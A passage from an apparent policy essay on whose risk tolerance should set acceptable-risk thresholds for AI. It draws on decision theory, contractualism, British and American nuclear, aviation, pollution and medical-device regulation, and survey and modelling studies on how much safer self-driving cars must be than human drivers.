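| Apply the risk function to each person first, then add up | 10 | 5.5 | Leave things as they are |

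If the regulator adds first, the total is certain to be 11, so the risk function has no risk to act on, even though both people would refuse the toss.

For AI, the order determines whether caution applies to individual risk or societal risk. The two AI systems described earlier pose the same risk to each person, but one causes 100 separate deaths a year while the other has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people at once. A regulator who starts with each person's gamble rates them equally. A regulator who starts with total deaths and uses r(p) = p² treats the possible disaster as equivalent to about 200 certain deaths, and so rates the second system about twice as bad. Neither order captures both the individual's objection to being put at risk and society's special concern about disasters.

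Mogensen argues that Buchak's reasons support starting with individuals. Buchak wants to justify a risk to each person who bears it, and it would be hard to justify the coin toss to two people who both refuse it. But a regulator who respects their refusal gives up a guaranteed higher total. In an example from the published version, Mogensen (2024), the two options differ only in which person gets which prize. Anyone who cares only about how good the outcomes are should be indifferent between them, but both people prefer the same option. A regulator who follows their preference must therefore care about something besides outcomes.

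The philosopher Richard Pettigrew prefers to add up welfare first, and then use a weighted average of everyone's risk functions in which cautious people count for more. In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), he replied to Mogensen's earlier draft. According to Mogensen, Pettigrew argues that decision-makers have to justify their choice of risk function to the people affected, but not every decision that follows from it. Mogensen finds this unpersuasive when everyone shares the same risk function and still rejects the decision. His objection seems right if the aim is to respect people's attitudes, though a regulator whose main aim is to save lives could accept Pettigrew's approach. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) proposes another solution, based on the complaints that individuals could make.

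Starting with individuals is also a problem in the case of future people, the group for whom Buchak's default seems most natural, because the decision itself may affect which people will exist. Mogensen argues that a gamble has no definite value for someone who exists in only some of its outcomes, because they have no level of welfare in the others. If he is right, a regulator can't work out what each possible future person would accept, so the most-averse standard is easier to apply to third parties who are already alive than to future people.

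### Consent and fair exchange

Buchak asks which risks a person might reasonably accept. A more direct argument for protecting cautious people is that imposing a risk on someone who rejects it wrongs them, even if their attitude is unreasonable and no harm follows. On this view, the landlord wrongs the tenant by running the email agent without permission, even if nothing leaks.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a similar right not to be put at risk by others and asks when it can be overridden. The right can't be absolute, because people could then stop one another from driving cars or burning coal, which would create what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

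Hansson looks for a workable exception by improving a rule step by step. If a risk were acceptable whenever its total benefits outweighed it, the landlord's saved time could justify any danger to the tenant, as long as it was worth more than the tenant's expected loss. Requiring the benefit to go to the person at risk would protect the tenant better, but it would also ban most traffic, since a stranger's car journey rarely helps the people it endangers.

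Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks, as drivers do. The tenant might accept the landlord's agent in return for being allowed to run an agent that reads the landlord's messages. The risks people exchange can also differ. Someone may live near a factory whose products they never use, while using products from another factory that endangers other people. Hansson would accept a risk if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed.

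Even this could permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's rule, mentioned earlier, therefore also requires the system to be equitable. Whoever imposes a risk has to justify exposing this particular tenant, and can't just point to a large total benefit.

The best reply to the objection that the most cautious people would forbid everything is probably that they can't veto each risk separately, but they can object to a system that gives them too little in return. But fairness alone doesn't set the threshold, because two tenants who receive the same share of the benefits can still disagree about whether a 0.3% risk is too high.

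### Risks that nobody could reasonably reject

In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is permissible if no one could reasonably reject the principle behind it, even if not everyone actually consents. A person's refusal therefore counts only if they have a good enough reason for it. Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed (the ex ante view) or what actually happens to people (the ex post view).

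Suppose an AI system gives each of a million people a benefit worth $50 a year and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death. The US transport department values a statistical life at $14.2 million, which puts the cost of that risk at $14.20 per person, so everyone seems to come out ahead. On the ex ante view, which judges the risk by each person's prospects beforehand, it's hard to see who could object. But on average one person a year dies, and on the ex post view, which judges it by what actually happens to people, that person's loss is a far stronger objection than anyone else's claim to $50.

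The ex post view protects victims but seems to forbid ordinary activities such as driving. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* still argues that contractualists should adopt it, because the ex ante view has implications they would find very hard to accept. The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with.

None of this accounts for differences in risk attitude. In the example, someone who dislikes risk more than the average worker in the wage studies might need $100 to accept the same chance of death, and so would have an ex ante complaint after all. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020), an article by Tobey Scharding in *Economics and Philosophy*, argues on these grounds that some people could reasonably reject the thresholds that two contractualist approaches produce. Scharding proposes calculating a population's average risk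 preference and permitting only thresholds below it.

But people more cautious than average could still reject such a threshold, and Scharding's own objection suggests that some could do so reasonably. The choice of average also matters, since four of the five groups rejected the limit set by the arithmetic mean of their tolerances. Averages are practical, but contractualists want a limit acceptable to each person, and it is hard to see how an average could be one.

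Compensation could meet some of these complaints. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) argues that ex ante contractualism doesn't adequately address what society owes people who, through no fault of their own, suffer severe harm from useful but risky activities. If a gamble was in everyone's interest beforehand, the ex ante view gives the victim little basis for a claim afterwards.

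A promise of compensation can also raise the risk people would accept. Suppose a leak would cost a tenant $10,000, and the tenant would accept a 0.1% chance of it. If the developer had to pay $8,000 to anyone affected, the tenant's loss would fall to $2,000, and the tenant would accept a chance of about 0.5% for the same benefit. The agent's 0.3% risk would then be acceptable. Compensation works for financial losses, but it works less well when secrets are exposed and not at all for someone who has died.

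### The precautionary principle and the cost of waiting

Supporters of strict limits on AI often appeal to the precautionary principle. Under its weaker form, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse failing to take precautions. Under its stronger form, the mere possibility of serious harm is a reason to take them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI despite the lack of scientific consensus about the threat. It also argues that designers who know they can't predict a system's effects should bear more responsibility for going ahead.

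Critics say the strong principle is poorly justified, is vague about what counts as serious harm, and does not account for the harm that precautions can do. Buchak proposes replacing it with the cautious risk function, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes but still counts the good ones, so a precaution can give up too much to be justified.

The difference is clearest when delaying deployment is also dangerous. Suppose a power grid has a 2% chance per year of a blackout that would do 1,000 units of harm. An AI control system would reduce the chance to 1%, but its minor faults would do 15 units of harm every year.

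| Rule | Keep the old system | Deploy the AI | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 20 | 25 | Keep the old system |
| Cautious risk function, r(p) = p² | 39.6 | 34.9 | Deploy the AI |
| Maximin, which compares the worst cases | 1,000 | 1,015 | Keep the old system |

The cautious person wants to deploy the AI because they are willing to accept more minor harm to make a blackout less likely. Maximin rules out deployment because of 15 units of minor harm, even though the AI would halve the chance of disaster. The strong precautionary principle gives no clear answer, since both options could lead to serious harm. A standard set by the most risk-averse people therefore favours delay when the main danger comes from the new system, and deployment when the system protects people from something worse.

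This calculation requires probabilities, which people often don't have for AI. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* notes that regulators may be tempted to use maximin when they can't assign probabilities. But then they have to decide which remote possibilities to include, or the worst case will almost always be a catastrophe. The philosopher Martin Peterson has shown that precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other widely accepted rules for making decisions, and *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* extends his results to cases with no reliable probabilities.

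Buchak's rule avoids Peterson's original conflict as long as making a good outcome more likely and a bad one less likely always counts as an improvement. She accepts that disputed probabilities remain an open problem. She suggests it may be enough to justify precautions if every credible estimate of a disaster's probability is above some minimum. The lowest estimates for extinction from AI are close to zero, so they may be too low to settle whether precautions are justified.

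### Who decides which attitudes are reasonable?

Whoever decides how cautious a reasonable person can be has much of the power to set the limit. A developer in this position could call its most cautious critics unreasonable. An official afraid of blame could accept almost any degree of caution as reasonable.

The judge could have less room for bias if they had to publish a risk function before seeing any system, and then apply it to every system. The function might resemble Buchak's rough limit on caution, although that limit would need the extra restriction for very rare events. Ruling on a function is also less insulting than ruling on people, because nobody has to call a particular tenant unreasonable.

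The choice of function won't always matter either. When the benefit was 1 and the loss from an accident was 100,000, one version of the most cautious reasonable person would accept a risk of up to 1 in 250,000, and the other up to 1 in 5 million. A system with a risk of 1 in 10 million would pass under both limits, and one with a risk of 1 in 10,000 would fail under both. But a system with a risk of 1 in a million would pass under the first limit and fail under the second, so the result would depend on the judge's view of reasonable caution.

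## Whose tolerance do regulators of other hazards use?

Regulators of nuclear power, aircraft, air pollution and medical devices have set limits for decades without settling which attitudes to risk are reasonable. Most looked at the risks people already ran, adjusted the figures by their own judgement and then invited comments. Few asked people how much risk they would accept. The US Food and Drug Administration surveyed patients who might be exposed, but each patient could refuse the risk.

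### Nuclear power in Britain

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on his public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station on the English coast. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He also wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". Until then, officials had tended to leave the subject to experts, some of whom said openly that most people only wanted to believe there was no risk.

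The outcome was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). The Health and Safety Commission, the body above HSE, invited comments and published all of them. HSE revised the document in 1992, after a second inquiry, at Hinkley Point, examined it closely. HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk if they live with it for the sake of a benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it and still want it reduced where possible. They accept a risk if they are willing to take it more or less as it is. HSE therefore needed an upper limit, above which a risk is intolerable, and a lower one, below which it is broadly acceptable.

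| Yearly risk of death | What the figure marks | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most a worker should face for much of a working life | Roughly the most that large groups of workers in any industry ordinarily accept |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should face from a large industrial plant | A tenth of the limit for workers |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for new nuclear power stations | A proposal by Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry |
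| 1 in 1 million | The level below which a risk is broadly acceptable | Comparison with everyday risks, such as electrocution at home |

The limit for workers is a form of revealed preference, reflecting the risks run by coalface miners, roofworkers and offshore oil workers. These workers are either among the most risk-tolerant large groups in the country or among those with the fewest other jobs to choose from. HSE divided the workers' limit by ten to set the limit for the public, and gave no calculation for that factor. Starr estimated that people accept a thousand times more risk from activities they choose. Dividing by a thousand would have produced a public limit of 1 in a million, the same as HSE's lower limit.

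HSE had no individual behaviour to study for large accidents, so it looked at what the authorities had already allowed. After safety improvements, the industrial site at Canvey Island on the Thames had about a 1-in-5,000 chance per year of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the yearly chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. HSE concluded that a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 was perhaps the most that society would tolerate for a major disaster, and that society might reasonably insist on a lower risk from nuclear power because it could choose to do without it. But engineers and officials had approved the Canvey Island and Thames Barrier figures, so these figures are weak evidence of what the public would have accepted.

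The public's views entered mainly through the inquiries and the comments on the draft, and HSE didn't claim a larger role for them. It wrote that Parliament and the public, not regulators, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. British law also makes that weighing a separate decision. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) explains that before anyone may introduce a new type of practice involving radiation, the government must decide whether its benefits outweigh the harm to health.

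### As low as reasonably practicable

A British plant whose risk is below the upper limit must still make that risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Its operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next safety measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case over a miner's death, and the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 made it a general duty. HSE expects operators to spend more relative to the benefit when the risk is just below the upper limit, and little or nothing when it is near the lower one.

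Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 2,000 neighbours to a 1-in-20,000 yearly risk of death, or 0.1 expected deaths a year in total. A new containment system would cut each neighbour's risk to 1 in 50,000 and so prevent 0.06 expected deaths a year. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the system is worth £120,000 a year, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it if it cost more. If the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit, the operator must pay up to £360,000 a year. With only 200 neighbours, that limit falls to £36,000 a year, although each neighbour faces the same risk.

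Between the two limits, the protection people get depends on what safety costs and how many of them there are, not on their risk tolerance. A practical advantage is that cautious and bold neighbours don't have to agree on a number before the operator installs a cheap safeguard. But somebody still has to decide what multiplier makes a disproportion "gross", and choosing it involves a judgement about risk. Koessler and colleagues cite critics who say that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

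The British government now largely shares the second complaint. Its review, published in November 2025, recommended that ministers, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. In its response of March 2026, the government listed "excessive risk aversion" among the barriers to building nuclear plants on time. Ministers told Parliament that an independent expert panel would review how regulators and industry interpret HSE's framework. The panel was due to report by June, and the government also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. In May, the government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill to carry out the 2025 review's recommendations, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026).

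In a July consultation, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2026), which now regulates nuclear safety in Britain, proposed raising the radiation level at which its inspectors stop asking for improvements. For people living off-site, the level in normal operation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. HSE estimated in 1992 that a worker who receives 1 millisievert a year runs an extra 1-in-20,000 yearly risk of death. If that ratio also holds for the public, the current level corresponds to a yearly risk of 1 in a million, the same as HSE's lower limit, and the proposed one to 1 in 200,000.

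ONR justified the new figure by citing the accuracy of dose measurements, the doses around existing sites and modern designs, and the legal duty to restrict exposure. These are sensible reasons for deciding where inspectors should spend their time, but they aren't evidence that residents would tolerate five times the risk. ONR invited the public to comment by September 18. It plans to publish the final principles by the end of 2026 and to update its risk framework once it has the expert panel's findings.

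### American limits based on other risks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, held workshops and a public comment period before publishing a trial version of its safety goals in 1983. It published the final version in 1986. Under the goals, people living near a nuclear plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Koessler and colleagues note that the commission had coal in mind.

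To turn "no significant additional risk" into a number, the commission allowed reactor accidents to add 0.1% to the risk of death that Americans already ran from other accidents. That background risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year:

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year

A similar goal for cancer allows 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes. With this method, the commissioners didn't have to ask what risk anyone would accept, but they still had to choose 0.1% over 1% or 0.01%. The limit also depends on the size of other risks, which has no obvious connection to people's tolerance for reactors. If deaths from road accidents and falls doubled, the permitted risk from a reactor would double too.

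The goal applies to the average person within a mile of the plant, whereas HSE's limit protects any member of the public. Suppose half the people within that mile face a risk of 9 in 10 million and the other half 1 in 10 million. Their average is 5 in 10 million, so the plant meets the American goal, but it would fail a British-style limit set at the same number. The size of the area also affects the average. The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. In 1986 the commission reduced this to 10 miles, so the lower risk to distant residents brought the average down less.

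The goals are also less binding than they look. Behrens and Özcan write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must keep the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core below 1 in 10,000. But the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020) classifies that figure as an objective, and contrasts it with Finland and France, where the law requires a limit ten times stricter. The commission uses its safety goals mainly to decide whether new requirements for plants are worthwhile. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to overhaul its regulations and reconsider its model of radiation risk and its version of ALARP.

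Aviation regulators also started from past accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance traces its limit of one in a billion per flight-hour to a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight-hours, roughly a tenth of which involved faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, and assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible failures that could each bring it down:

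1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole flight. If all 100 types of failure were exactly at the limit, someone who flew 100 hours a year would face a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 from them, ten times what HSE calls broadly acceptable. The agency replaced its 1988 guidance in 2024 but kept the figure. Passengers' tolerance influenced the limit only indirectly, through an accident rate that hadn't stopped them from flying.

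### The most exposed person

Pollution regulators often look first at the people who live closest to a hazard, whose risk an average can hide. The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act require the Environmental Protection Agency to consider stricter rules for a type of factory if its emissions give the most exposed person a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million or more. The agency's 1989 policy on benzene, which the amendments preserved, treats a lifetime risk of about 1 in 10,000 for that person as roughly the upper limit of acceptable risk. The agency has traditionally estimated this risk for a hypothetical person who spends 70 years at the most polluted spot where people could live.

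For ozone and other common pollutants, the law requires standards that protect the people whose health is most sensitive, such as people with asthma. A 1970 Senate report explained that a standard should protect a representative sample of the sensitive group, not necessarily its most sensitive member. Congress faced the same problem as defenders of the most-averse standard, who need to protect cautious people without letting one extremely cautious person set the threshold.

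Protecting the most exposed person is different from adopting the most cautious person's tolerance. The rule determines whose exposure the regulator measures, but it doesn't set the limit for that exposure. A neighbour who would refuse even a 1-in-10-million risk gets the same protection as one who would accept a much larger risk.

The same is true of stricter limits for schools, hospitals and prisons. In the Federal Railroad Administration's report, Ehrhart, Brooks and colleagues explain that these places get extra protection partly because their occupants can't quickly evacuate from something like a slow leak. A derailed train carrying liquefied gas may leave nobody time to escape. They therefore recommended that regulators automatically accept the risk from such trains only if it is below 3 in 10 million a year for everybody. For less vulnerable people, a regulator could still approve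 a risk of up to 5 in 100,000 if it was as low as reasonably practicable. The stricter limit is based on people's ability to escape, not their opinions about risk.

The main criticism of the most-exposed-person rule is that it doesn't account for how many people are at risk. Suppose one factory exposes 30 people in a valley to a lifetime cancer risk of 3 in a million each, and another exposes 5 million people in a city to 0.8 in a million each. A limit of 1 in a million for the most exposed person would stop the first factory, where about 0.0001 cancers are expected, and permit the second, where four are expected. HSE likewise wrote of nuclear plants that the risk to an individual isn't an adequate measure of the total risk. Under the benzene policy, regulators also consider the expected number of cancers in the whole exposed population.

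### Patients who want the device

The Food and Drug Administration has used people's stated risk tolerance much more directly. In *Incorporating Patient-Preference Evidence into Regulatory Decision Making*, Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) surveyed 540 American adults with obesity about weight-loss devices. Respondents chose repeatedly between imaginary devices that differed in features such as weight lost, how long the loss lasted, side effects and the chance of dying. Because no device was best in every way, the choices showed how much of one feature people would give up for another.

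A simplified version of the calculation gives each device a score:

score = a × weight loss − b × risk of death

Someone prefers the device to no treatment when the score is above zero, so the highest risk they would tolerate is a × weight loss ÷ b. The researchers built a tool that calculates either the highest risk of death patients would tolerate for a given weight loss or the smallest weight loss that would make a given risk worthwhile. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would want to lose about 10% of their body weight for five years in return for accepting a 0.01% risk of death.

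The agency could use these answers without averaging them. In January 2015 it approved the Maestro Rechargeable System, an implant that blocks nerve signals between the brain and the stomach. In the main trial, patients with a working implant lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight in a year than patients in the control group, short of the trial's goal of a 10-point difference. The agency's announcement mentioned the survey, which had found that some patients would accept the device's risks for the weight loss it was likely to provide. The agency issued general guidance on patient-preference evidence in 2016 and proposed a revised version in 2024.

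Suppose 20% of patients would accept a given implant and 80% would refuse it. Both the median standard and the most-averse standard would keep it off the market. Approval makes the 20% better off by their own judgment and leaves the other 80% no worse off, since nobody has to have the operation. The patients who choose the implant also bear its risk, so the regulator can let each person's own tolerance decide. The regulator still has to make sure that the benefit is real, that patients understand the risk and that at least some informed patients would take it.

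The argument weakens when the risk spreads to other people, because a patient's consent covers only the risk to that patient. A patient dying of kidney failure might gladly accept a transplanted pig kidney, but the organ could carry an animal virus that infects the patient's family and then others. American health authorities have therefore called for lifelong monitoring of such patients and precautions for their close contacts.

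Some AI products resemble the weight-loss implant. If an AI medical adviser gives poor diet advice, most of the harm falls on the user, so a developer could survey patients and offer the adviser to those who would accept its risks. The email agent is closer to the pig kidney because it also puts the landlord's tenants at risk.

### Why limits for the same disaster differ

If these methods measured the public's tolerance well, we would expect regulators to set similar limits for similar harms. Many do for individual risk, where a common limit is a 1 in a million chance of death per year. But Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, so the agreement is not independent evidence that people accept this risk. Authorities disagree about accidents that kill 1,000 people, and the yearly chance they consider acceptable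 ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

| Rule for accidents with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable above (per year) | Acceptable below (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| British limits for transporting dangerous substances | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| US standard for liquefied natural gas plants | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Dutch limit for nuclear plants | 10⁻⁹ | no separate figure |
| Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ |

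The British and Swiss figures differ by a factor of 100,000, partly because the limits cover different things. A yearly limit of 1 in a million per kilometre of railway would allow a total risk of 1 in 100,000 on a 10-kilometre line and 1 in 1,000 on a 1,000-kilometre line. The Federal Railroad Administration report recommends judging the whole route for this reason. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The total permitted risk hardly changed, even though the new limit is more than three times as high as each old one.

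The rest reflects real disagreement, especially about disasters. The American gas standard divides the permitted chance of an accident by the number of deaths, so an accident that kills 1,000 people must be 100 times less likely than one that kills 10, and the permitted number of expected deaths is the same for both. The Dutch nuclear rule divides by the square of the number of deaths, so the larger accident must be 10,000 times less likely, and its permitted number of expected deaths is 100 times smaller. Squaring the number of deaths builds a collective risk attitude into the formula. The effect grows with the size of the disaster. If regulators extended both formulas to a million deaths, the Dutch limit would be a million times stricter than the upper American one.

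Few regulators seem to have derived their limits from a systematic comparison of costs and benefits, but maritime regulators did. They took aviation as their model because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They estimated aviation's benefits from airlines' revenue, calculated the benefit per death, and applied the same ratio to shipping. This at least makes the limit depend on what people gain, but it counts only benefits that somebody pays for. Koessler and colleagues point out that a scientific advance made with AI might never appear in the developer's revenue.

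### What carries over to AI

In the four industries that Behrens and Özcan compared with AI (nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation), government agencies usually define acceptable risk, and companies have to show that their products meet the standard. Neither that division of roles nor the British practice of publishing a proposed limit with the reasons for it depends on the technology. ALARP (keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable") could also apply before anyone can estimate the total risk of an AI system. A developer who finds that a cheap safeguard blocks half of an agent's unauthorised actions has good reason to install it, whether the risk of serious harm is 1% or 0.01%.

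A numerical upper limit is harder to transfer to AI, because using one requires estimating the risk. Aviation had data from millions of flight-hours, whereas AI developers have few recorded accidents and, as Koessler and colleagues note, a poor understanding of why their systems fail. The lack of large accidents alone doesn't rule out an estimate. Nuclear engineers had the same problem, so they added up the failure rates of pumps, valves and other components, for which they had data, and then allowed for human error and events they might have missed. HSE judged that in a well-designed system, human factors would raise the probability of a large release by less than a factor of ten.

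An AI model has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates. Backups are also less useful if they share flaws. If two independent monitors each miss 1% of an agent's dangerous actions, both will miss about 1 in 10,000. If the second monitor is a copy of the first, it may miss the same actions, and the rate stays at 1 in 100. HSE warned of a similar problem with software in 1992, citing experiments in which programmers working separately on the same task sometimes made similar mistakes.

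Location is the other obstacle. A nuclear regulator can identify the house most exposed to a plant and hold a hearing in the nearest town. Anyone with an internet connection may be exposed to a cyberattack carried out with AI, and Koessler and colleagues suggest that an AI limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world. Even a thorough public consultation in one country would then leave out most of the people at risk. Existing national limits wouldn't settle the threshold either, because they differ. An AI system with a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of killing 1,000 people would be acceptable under the British transport limits but would exceed the Swiss ones by a factor of 100.

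## How safe must a self-driving car be, and by whose standard?

Self-driving cars avoid two of the problems that make other AI systems hard to regulate, because their crashes provide data on the risk and human drivers provide an obvious benchmark. People still disagree about how much safer than human drivers the cars should be. Survey respondents have asked for cars that are several times as safe, while some researchers argue that waiting for them would lead to many avoidable deaths.

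### Four to five times as safe

The Australian survey on AI catastrophe covered only a 1% risk, so its results can't be used to find the median tolerance. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people in China about a range of risks. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent compared those answers with the answers of 549 people in South Korea to a similar survey.

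Interviewers approached people in places such as parks and shopping malls, and gave each of them a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving cars, chosen at random. After reading some accident statistics, respondents judged eight levels of risk, from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million. They could answer "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers counted only "easy" and "fully" as acceptance, and fitted a curve:

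percentage who accept = a − b × log₁₀(yearly risk of death)

Here b is the number of percentage points that acceptance loses when the risk becomes ten times larger. Setting the percentage to 50 and solving for the risk gives the median tolerance:

log₁₀(median tolerance) = (a − 50) ÷ b

With invented values of a = −70 and b = 20, the result is −6, or 1 in a million. The method doesn't require people to name their own limit, which few could do. The curve is less useful for the most-averse standard, because the most cautious person's tolerance may be far below the smallest risk in the questionnaire.

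| Yearly deaths per million people | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Half of respondents accept this from human-driven cars | 2.1 | 10 |
| Half of respondents accept this from self-driving cars | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Actual road deaths | 188 | 85 |

At the median, respondents in China wanted self-driving cars to be 4.2 times as safe, and those in South Korea wanted them to be 4.5 times as safe. The ratio was similar at other levels of acceptance, which is where the figure of four to five times comes from. The ratio for injuries was lower, at 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea.

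The bottom row of the table shows why these medians are hard to use directly. Half of the Chinese respondents would accept a self-driving car only if its risk were about 376 times lower than the actual risk on China's roads. But they also rejected the existing risk from human drivers, which was about 90 times what they would accept. A regulator who applied the median standard literally would have to ban human drivers. Liu and colleagues suggest that being four to five times as safe as human drivers could mark the boundary of tolerable risk, and they treat the much stricter figures as a guide to what would be broadly acceptable. The four-to-five-times ratio seems the better guide for policy, since people do tolerate the risk on today's roads.

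The scoring may also overstate respondents' caution. Someone who finds a risk "hard to accept" but would live with it to get to work counts as rejecting it, although British nuclear regulators would say this person tolerates it.

In a follow-up, the researchers told 292 Chinese students that either a taxi driver or a self-driving car was as safe as human drivers are on average. On a ten-point scale, students rated the acceptability of the trip's risk at 5.4 with the human driver and 4.7 with the self-driving car. Lower trust accounted for the gap, but fear and dread did not. Korean students gave similar answers. If the students distrusted the car because they doubted the safety figure, part of the demand for extra safety comes from a belief about the risk, which good independent evidence could change.

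Another 120 Koreans, who were told that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, accepted its risk as readily as others had accepted a human driver's. That fits the earlier result, but the researchers didn't test three or ten times as safe, which might have produced similar ratings. The participants in the follow-ups were mostly young, and none of the samples was representative.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

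In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% of the 1,745 people in their first survey would ride in a car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated their own driving more highly demanded safer cars. In a second survey, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers.

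Those claims can't all be true, but more of them can be than it seems. Crash statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that crashes at the average rate is "somewhere between drunk and sober", as Goodall (2021) puts it. According to Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what’s safe enough?*, drunkenness is a factor in 29% of fatal accidents. If drunk drivers cover 2% of all miles and account for that 29%, everyone else's fatal accident rate is 0.71 ÷ 0.98, or about 72% of the average. A car 10% safer than average has 90% of the average rate, so a typical sober driver who switched to it would face about 24% more risk. That driver could refuse the car without being unusually cautious or overconfident.

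Shariff and colleagues also tested whether correcting people's overconfidence would make them less demanding. They told half of the 1,925 participants in a third survey that most people overrate themselves. These participants then placed themselves at the 61st percentile of drivers on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They became less demanding about human taxi drivers, but not measurably less demanding about self-driving cars. Overconfidence therefore explains only part of the demand for safety.

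These answers describe what riders want for themselves. Someone who would never get into a self-driving car may not mind if a neighbour does, so the 11% figure is a poor guide to which cars regulators should allow. The Chinese and Korean questions were closer to the decision regulators face, because they were about deaths per head of population, including people outside the car.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of a backlash

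A car that is four to five times as safe as a human driver has 75% to 80% fewer crashes. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American think tank, used a model to estimate how many lives would be lost by waiting for such a car. They compared policies that allow sales once cars are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver.

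In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of US miles after 40 years, saving about 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars. People adopt these faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios, and earlier introduction saved more lives over the long term in all of them. Compared with waiting for cars that are 75% to 90% safer, it could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. If the respondents' standard delayed deployment, roughly that many more people could die.

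Much depends on the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company, and wrote that this did not influence the report.

A much simpler model, with partly invented numbers, helps explain where the saved lives come from. Suppose human drivers alone would cause 37,000 deaths a year, about the US figure for 2016, and self-driving cars take over another 2% of all miles each year after their launch. If they launch early, they are 10% safer than human drivers for five years and 75% safer after that. Regulators who insist on 75% from the start delay the launch by five years if testing improves the cars as fast as real traffic would, and by ten years if it doesn't. In the backlash case, an early launch leads to a ban after three years, and the cars return ten years later, 75% safer but with no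 customers.

| Policy | Deaths prevented over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Launch when 10% safer | 109,000 |
| Wait five years for cars that are 75% safer | 67,000 |
| Wait ten years for cars that are 75% safer | 31,000 |
| Launch when 10% safer, followed by a ten-year ban | 16,000 |

During their first five years, the slightly safer cars prevent only about 1,100 deaths. Nearly all the benefit of launching early comes from the head start in adoption, which a ban would eliminate. On average, launching early saves more lives than waiting ten years unless the chance of a ban is above 84%. Compared with waiting five years, the threshold is 46%.

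Some backlash is likely. Shariff and colleagues cite polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, the month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Kalra herself warned that one crash could "grind the industry to a halt." She thought the right standard was between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

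In this kind of calculation, the public's risk tolerance matters only because ignoring it might lead to more deaths later. A regulator who expected no protest would approve the car early, even if most people considered it too dangerous. But under the median standard, the regulator would delay it whether or not anyone protested.

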